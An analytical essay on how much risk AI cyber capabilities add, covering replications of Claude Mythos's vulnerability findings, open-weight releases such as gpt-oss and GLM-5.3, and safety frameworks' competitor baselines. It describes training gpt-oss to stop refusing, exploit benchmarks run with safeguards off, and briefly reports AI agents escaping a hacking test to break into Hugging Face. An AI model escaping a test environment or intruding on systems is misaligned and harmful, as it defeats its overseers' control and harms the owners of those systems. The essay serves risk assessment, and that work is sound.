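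Others later used two of these discoveries as test cases. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. FreeBSD copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space that held 96, and an attacker could use the overflow to take complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues called this flaw relatively straightforward.

The other, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. OpenBSD numbers the data it sends, and the numbers eventually wrap around to zero, like an old car's odometer. An attacker could choose a number that OpenBSD treated as below one limit and above another. OpenBSD then tried to write to an invalid memory address and crashed.

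### AISLE's test

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, responded within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed the two functions (self-contained pieces of code) that contained the flaws to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model had one attempt and no tools.

The FreeBSD prompt included the facts that the function handled network data and that the incoming message set the length of one field, which the flaw depends on. All eight models found the flaw. The OpenBSD prompt included an instruction to consider what happened when the numbers wrapped around, which is where the error lay. Even with this hint, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning. Another model recovered part of it, and one that had done well on FreeBSD labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

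A reader then gave one of the models the patched FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test on both versions, with three runs each. Every model spotted the flaw in the old code every time, but the six models that completed the test were right about the patched code in only 6 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was always right about both versions.

A model that calls everything flawed would also get a perfect score on flawed code. These models did better than that, since most correctly worked out how much space was left, but they would have been hard to use in a real search. Suppose, with invented numbers, a program has 10,000 functions and 10 are flawed. A model that spots all 10 but wrongly flags a tenth of the others will produce 1,009 reports, of which about 1% are real.

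Fort was open about most of these limits. He wrote that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and that they did not show open models finding a flaw and building a working attack from start to finish. Others were less careful. Vidoc Security wrote in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that the capabilities were "already available in public models", and the news site The Decoder ran the story as *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

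### Semgrep's test

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), a test closer to what Mythos had done. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability, with no hint about what to look for. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were much stronger than most of the models AISLE had used. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none of the 80 attempts gave a complete and correct account of the flaw.

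Some models came close. GPT-5.4 identified the right FreeBSD function and part of how the flaw worked in two of its eight attempts. Opus 4.6 found the right function in seven, but only after blaming something else.

Semgrep then showed the models only the flawed function, and most of them improved sharply. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts on the whole file, but when given just the function, it got at least two of the flaw's three components right every time.

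Semgrep's result is weaker evidence about what these models could do with more attempts. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, it will miss eight times in a row about 66% of the time, but it will almost certainly find the flaw at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD. Semgrep did not test Mythos, so the results don't show how Mythos would have done with one file and eight attempts.

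Other details of the set-up also affect the results. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts in Vidoc Security's test. Vidoc and Semgrep must have given the model different help or graded its answers differently.

### A scan without the answers

Fort answered the complaint about hints with a better experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner sends every file in a program to a cheap model, asks it to look for common kinds of memory error, and has it review its own findings several times. Six models, each working through the whole 1,653-line file, found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file in only 1 of 18.

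Fort then scanned the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. The scan produced hundreds of findings, and he used AI coding assistants to help him review the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported. One was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. The model fees for all the experiments that weekend were less than $100.

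These new bugs are AISLE's best evidence, because nobody could have told the model where they were. They show that cheap models could already find real flaws in an important program. But Fort did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again. And in a full scan, people would have looked at the FreeBSD flaw only if it ranked near the top of those hundreds of findings.

### curl and Firefox

Software maintainers have reported evidence on both sides. curl, a program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. In May, someone who had run Mythos on curl sent its founder, Daniel Stenberg, a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools, and he called the excitement "primarily marketing". He also acknowledged that those tools,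 including AISLE's, had already led to two or three hundred fixes, so Mythos had only the harder bugs left to find.

AISLE's system then found six more vulnerabilities, which according to AISLE (2026) were a third of the 18 that curl fixed in its June release. In August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more vulnerabilities. Fort (2026) reported in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE sent in 29 findings over the following days, and that curl's team accepted another six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

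The August comparison is fairly clean because Stenberg had published the result for Mythos before AISLE began, though AISLE would have been less likely to advertise a scan that found nothing. However, both comparisons are between Mythos and AISLE's whole commercial system, and AISLE does not say which models that system used. They show that a specialist company could beat Mythos on curl, but somebody with a free model and no such system might have found nothing.

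Firefox's bug counts suggest that Mythos did add to what other models could do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the browser's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. They credited Mythos with 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, and rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. Roughly 37 more bugs fixed in other releases came from Mythos, and about as many came from other models.

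This is a huge increase, but it does not measure how much Mythos added beyond what public models could do. Mozilla had built its search system using Opus 4.6, which also found many bugs. Mozilla credits improvements in both the system and the models, and does not say how many bugs Opus 4.6 would have found with the same effort in April.

### Building the attack

A flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. Fort had also asked his cheap models how to attack FreeBSD, and they gave sensible outlines. The attack code was too long to fit in one message, and none of them proposed Mythos's solution of splitting it across several. Some suggested other workarounds, which Fort did not test. He thought Mythos might be ahead here, but that building exploits mattered less for defence.

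He is right about defenders, who can usually fix a flaw without building an attack on it. But Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model to everyone, including attackers, who need exploits.

Mythos far outperformed Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on published benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript code on web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on LessWrong, cites another benchmark, ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the equivalent part of Chrome. Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by then, did so with one or two.

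The same essay reports that the two models scored about equally in a simulated attack on a company network without defences, and that GPT-5.5 was cheaper to run. So Mythos may have added little to what public models could do in ordinary hacking, but a great deal in building new exploits. The evidence on exploits is narrow, since both benchmarks concern browsers' JavaScript software.

### Who benefits from each answer

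Anthropic sells access to Mythos, and a reputation for having built something too powerful to release is good advertising. AISLE sells a rival product, mainly on the basis that it doesn't depend on any one model. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos marketing hype, and he advises AISLE, according to the LessWrong essay. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, has owned AISLE since November, according to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in its finding that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious code for them, because it makes such software.

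Each company gave outsiders some way to check its work. AISLE published its models' full answers, and Semgrep published its benchmark. Anthropic could not safely describe unpatched flaws, so it published digital fingerprints of its reports. Once the flaws are fixed and Anthropic releases the reports, anyone can check them against the fingerprints.

### Knowing where to look

Everyone who tried to match Mythos on the two flaws already knew that they existed, where they were and roughly how they worked. A replication that starts from the right function leaves out most of the search, and checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost up to $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so Carlini and colleagues warned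 that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

People made the same mistake before AI. According to Semgrep, many companies rushed to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, after it was announced in 2014. In the hydrogen bomb dispute, Ray Kidder could pick out the revealing articles from years of physics journals partly because he designed such weapons and knew what the articles revealed.

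A replication therefore supports the already-public claim only if it starts from what an outsider would have known before the announcement. (Afterwards the outsider knows more, because the announcement is itself an attention hazard.) Five questions help in judging one:

1. **Did the cheap model start with the same information?** A file name or a hint removes part of the search. A model trained after the announcement may also have read the answer.
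2. **Did it do the same task?** Explaining an error in one function is different from searching an operating system.
3. **Did the researchers count false positives?** Someone has to check every report, including the wrong ones.
4. **Did it produce a finished result?** For a claim about discovery, this means a flaw that the maintainers confirm. For a claim about attacks, it means an exploit that works.
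5. **Was the cost comparable?** The total should include failed runs, human review and the work of building the search system.

Anthropic's comparison of Mythos with its older models does well on most of these. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. Mythos took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

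| | AISLE's first test | AISLE's FreeBSD scan | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting information | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Same task | No | Finding flaws only | Yes |
| False positives counted | Later, for one function | Only among the top findings | Yes, since only real crashes scored |
| Finished result | No | Confirmed bugs, no working attack | Yes |
| Comparable cost | Search left out | Under $100, not counting labour | Mythos cost more per run |

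Mythos cost five times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as Opus 4.6, so a fairer test would have given Opus 4.6 several runs for each Mythos run. It would also have included a search system as good as AISLE's and the best open-weight models of the time, which came out months before GLM-5.3.

Even a replication that passed all five tests would not show who could have carried it out. Fort's main conclusion was that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". If so, people who had only a free model still lacked much of what they needed. They would have needed less with Mythos, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. AISLE has since narrowed that gap by publishing its scanner for anyone to use.

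## How much does another downloadable model add?

AISLE compared cheap public models with one that Anthropic had withheld. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs instead to compare that model with the ones people can already download. OpenAI had to consider this early, when it developed a language model that is weak by today's standards.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It planned to release the larger ones in stages, so that researchers could look for misuse in between. It also considered how soon others were likely to build and publish an equivalent. The second version came out in May and the third, about half the size of the full model, on 20 August. Two days later, students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of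 computing.

OpenAI did not publish the original until 5 November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. By then, anyone had been able to download a model of that size for more than ten weeks.

OpenAI also compared the full GPT-2 model with its previous release, which was half the size. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller one. OpenAI thought this increase was small enough to favour publication. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though that may only mean GPT-2 was not much use to criminals.

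### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. By then people could download several strong Chinese models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested the version they were about to release and reported how often it refused harmful requests. The refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

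In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had millions of dollars for computing and could train an existing model further but not build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

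The biology training worked fairly well. The altered model scored about the same as Kimi K2 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in protocols. It was clearly better than all three rival models at troubleshooting experiments, but so was the original gpt-oss. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to fall short of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three.

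The hacking training achieved very little. In simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible in biology or hacking.

The researchers who altered gpt-oss admitted that they had not trained the rival models in the same way. Let g be the score of the altered gpt-oss, r a rival's score as tested, and r* the score the rival would have reached with the same training and tools. An attacker could already have produced r*, so the release adds g − r*, but the study measured g − r. The extra training would normally raise the rival's score, so r* is larger than r and the study overestimated what gpt-oss added. With invented numbers,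 if g is 60, r is 55 and r* is 59, the measured gain is 5 points but the true gain is 1.

The asymmetry made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's case for releasing it. It also means the rivals were more dangerous than their scores suggested. A developer would bias the comparison in its own model's favor if it tested that model as released against rivals that users had already altered.

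Wallace and colleagues may not have gotten the best performance out of gpt-oss, an effort researchers call elicitation. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and their hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A better-equipped attacker might have raised g further. They also judged added risk only by test scores, but a model that is easier to run or alter could add risk even with the same scores.

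### Measuring the gap in months

A gap of three to five points on a biology test is hard for most people to interpret, so researchers often express it as a length of time. They take the best downloadable model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the months between the two release dates.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience. The other was a set of simulated networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main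 example had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Downloadable model | Short tasks | Simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

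Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on the simulated network, and the headline range is accurate for it only on the short tasks.

The downloadable models were cheaper to run. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

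UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It also used fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. A model that got stuck may have lacked hacking skill or may just have been bad at sustaining a long task.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows that models can improve a lot in four months. The ExploitBench test gives a model each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with its patch, and awards partial credit for progress towards a complete attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos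 Preview, which both appeared in April.

The gap in months measures the age of the closed model that an open-weight model matches. It doesn't predict when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones. UK AISI warned that its findings did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

The measure also leaves out the effect of safeguards, which matters to criminals. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to test their capabilities, which ordinary customers cannot do. GLM-5.2 never refused to help with any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. A downloadable model that is four months behind may be the most capable one available to someone whom a closed model would refuse or report.

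### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. Open-weight models still seemed some way from repeating the April jump.

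Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August, but held back the weights for the safety evaluation and published them on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the 28 August date, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 29 August that the weights had been released the previous evening (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is a different model, released separately.

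Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but it became better at exploiting them than the company had intended. Z.ai reported these ExploitBench scores:

| Model | Downloadable? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 was about 24 points behind the best closed model and 22 points ahead of the best model that people could already download. It therefore extended the frontier only when compared with other downloadable models. The closed models also made better use of additional time. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's results on another test, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

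GLM-5.3 was much closer to April's Mythos Preview than to Mythos 5, which came out in June. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was three points lower than Z.ai's, so GLM-5.3 would probably have scored around 48% to 51% by CAISI's method, a little below Mythos Preview's 57.2%. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later Fasano and colleagues reported that it had produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview had produced 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, they succeeded about 12% and 14% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

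Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry, using an Epoch AI index, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that the company had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

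Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. Its researchers had inserted flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts they examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which in some cases gave it an early clue. A model that remembers the original program can notice what someone has changed, but memory doesn't help it find an unknown flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also reconstructed code from memory, so this may have inflated every model's scores without changing the ranking.

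GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking browsers but lagged several months behind on a broader range of hacking tasks. Browser attacks are an important exception, since an attacker can use them against anyone who visits a website.

### Has anyone used it for a serious attack?

Lambert noted in October that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The main evidence since then comes from tests. At the end of that month, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox in more detail. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to break into all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

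Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment, so $1,000 is the price of repeating an attack once somebody has done this groundwork. Such an attack previously required considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to break into Chrome and failed.

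Lambert's observation is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, which implied that the effects would quickly be obvious. It is weaker evidence against a moderate rise in attacks. When hackers use a closed model, its developer can see what they ask for, and Anthropic has documented several such cases. Z.ai can't see what people ask GLM-5.3 when they run it on their own machines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GLM-5.3 makes possible ten additional serious attacks a month and that investigators publicly trace 5% of them to the model. The chance that they trace none in the first month is about 60%. After three months it falls to about 21%, so a continued lack of traced attacks would gradually become more reassuring. But criminals may take months to build a new tool into their work, in which case there would be few attacks to trace in the first few months, even if investigators could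 trace every one.

### What did holding back Mythos Preview achieve?

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) says Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights 143 days later, on 28 August.

This is a sensible way to count if the concern is building exploits, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into partial attacks and combine these into complete ones. For attacks on company networks, the period was much shorter. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5, also from April, was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public,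 though with safeguards. If Barry's index is the right measure, no downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview's overall ability even by 28 August.

Anthropic's decision also accounts for only part of the 143 days. The realistic alternative was to sell Mythos Preview to everyone with safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Some criminals would have got round the safeguards, but nobody would have had the weights. Z.ai might have reached the same level on the same day whatever Anthropic did. The restriction therefore achieved little unless the safeguards on a public version would have failed often.

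Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in that time, or at least 70 a day. Finding a flaw prevented an attack only if users received a fix in time and an attacker would otherwise have discovered the flaw. Herr and colleagues' records from 2017 suggest that attackers would have rediscovered 13% of the flaws within a year. At that rate, if software makers fixed 6,000 of the 10,000 in time (an invented figure), the head start denied attackers 780 flaws. If AI raised the rate of rediscovery to 30%, the head start denied them 1,800. A head start therefore helps defenders more when attackers are about to get better at finding flaws.

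It probably also gave users a safer period for installing software fixes issued in the summer than for those issued in the autumn. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack within two days, and fewer people could do that before 28 August.

But even a well-defended program was still vulnerable after five months. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of bugs, yet all of GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

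Z.ai's 14-day delay was about a tenth as long as the interval after Mythos Preview. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, so two weeks allows two rounds of fixes for problems that Z.ai's security partners found immediately. Two weeks is very little time for a hospital or factory that updates its equipment once a year.

Z.ai's licence did little to control misuse of GLM-5.3 after release. It requires a security review only from organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to outside customers as a service. KIberblick described the hardware as a serious obstacle because the model needs at least 217 gigabytes, but a criminal can rent suitable computers.

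### The argument over open weights

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Closed models can also cause harm. A few weeks before Brockman's warning, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their weights.

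Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that the company has never asked for a ban on open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues objected to the combination of strong hacking ability and weak safeguards. In practice, this is still an objection to publishing the weights of the most capable models, because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that users cannot remove.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has disagreed with Amodei more fundamentally. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he argued that people who want to develop AI safely should do it in the open, where others can examine the work. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, and open-weight models give many more organisations a reason to buy chips of their own. Huang's argument is strongest for flaws that outsiders can find and the developer can correct. It is weaker for a dangerous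 ability, because outsiders may find it but the developer cannot remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

Other supporters emphasise practical benefits. UK AISI, which takes the risks seriously, notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending private data to anyone, adapt them to their own needs, and rely on them without worrying that the supplier will withdraw them. A small software project that Anthropic or OpenAI has not approved for restricted access can use GLM-5.3 to search its own code. The editorial comment in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* welcomed the competition and asked for more such models.

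A column in Lawfare called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run something like Mythos 5 at home, and to focus on improving security. The record supports the column's view insofar as restriction is meant to work permanently. But improving security takes time, so a delay of a few months is most useful to those who follow the column's advice.

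Joshua Saxe wants American companies to publish more open-weight models, but he thinks the downloadable ones have already changed crime. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back. They would gain more from a private assistant that helps with many ordinary parts of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through a network, than from one that excels at writing exploits. If he is right, much of the added harm became possible in June with GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 added less than its exploit scores suggest. Tests of browser attacks would then be the wrong way to measure how much each new model helps ordinary criminals, though still a good way to measure how much it helps spies and other skilled attackers.

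Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Ament and colleagues thought that, despite the company's precautions, the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning fixes into attacks. A slightly stronger model could add a lot of risk even though many people already have GLM-5.3 on their computers, because GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome, which has far more users than Firefox's 200 million. If a model that scored a few points higher on a benchmark could break into Chrome, its release would put a much larger group of people at risk.

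## What happens when each developer measures risk against the last release?

A developer that publishes a model slightly stronger than GLM-5.3 can truthfully call it a small step. The next developer can say the same of a model slightly stronger than that one. The total risk can become very large without anyone lying or making a mistake, because each developer measures only against the previous release.

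Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, distinguish two baselines that a developer might use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already get. OpenAI used a post-AI baseline when it compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used, so two companies could both report "little added risk" and mean very different things.

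### Ten small steps

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that criminals would carry out 1,000 serious attacks a year without AI, and that each of ten releases raises the current number by 5%. After n releases there would be 1,000 × 1.05ⁿ attacks a year.

| Release | Attacks a year afterwards | Rise since the last release | Rise since the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,050 | 5% | 5% |
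| Fifth | 1,276 | 5% | 28% |
| Tenth | 1,629 | 5% | 63% |

A company that refused to publish any model that raised the risk by more than 10% would approve all ten releases. Compounding accounts for only a small part of the total, since ten releases that each added 50 attacks would still bring it to 1,500. The bigger problem is that nobody adds up the increases. If five developers each published three such models a year, the number of attacks would double within the year.

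Percentages also hide that the increases are getting bigger. The first release adds 50 attacks a year and the tenth adds 78, though both developers report a 5% increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Small steps are also very hard to detect. If 5% of people in an uplift trial succeeded at a dangerous task with the last model and 5.25% succeeded with the new one, researchers would need nearly 100,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect the effect of all ten steps together, they would need about 830 in each group. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one will therefore almost always find no significant difference.

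The 5% is an assumption. If a new model only does what existing ones do, for the same people, it may add nothing, and then the post-AI baseline gives the right answer. Better defences could also reduce the number of attacks between releases.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other models can help estimate how much risk one release adds. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially. It especially criticizes judging each open-weight release against the one before, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

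### What the companies' policies allow

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. Williams and colleagues found 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The four clearest read as follows at that time:

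| Company and version | How other developers' models could affect its decision | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to reduce it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones | Confirm this rigorously, do not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
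| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might lower its security if public models with weaker security were about as capable | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The catastrophe would not occur without this particular model |

The other two, Microsoft and Amazon, were vaguer. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

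OpenAI's conditions were the strictest, but they would still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 90 and a rival's 50. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, it could drop to 51 and still be more protective than the rival.

Meta's test has a logical problem. If two models are available and either could help a terrorist group carry out an attack it could not manage alone, the attack does not depend on either one, so neither "uniquely" enables it. The test would catch Meta's model if the other had not been released, but not if a less careful developer had released it first. Read literally, the test would also miss a model that raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 50%, because the catastrophe could have happened anyway.

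Google DeepMind's clause covers only security, meaning protection against theft of the model's weights. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, seems to reflect this reasoning. Williams and colleagues read the Code's sixth commitment as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones when considering security risks. They found it less clear whether a company could use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against harmful use.

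Google DeepMind had also removed an earlier, broader statement that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the September version down because it let the company justify releasing a model by how little risk the model added relative to competitors.

### Anthropic's new policy

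Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October 2024, Anthropic added the broader clause about competitors, which it has since replaced.

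Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to doing the latter on its own. It says the previous policy had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. That overstates the earlier commitment, since the 2024 clause had already allowed an exception.

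Anthropic took on new disclosure duties at the same time. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the industry-wide risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

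Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" limits which risks count. Nobody can undo the risk from a model that people have already downloaded, but a rival's plan to release one next year may depend on what Anthropic does in the meantime.

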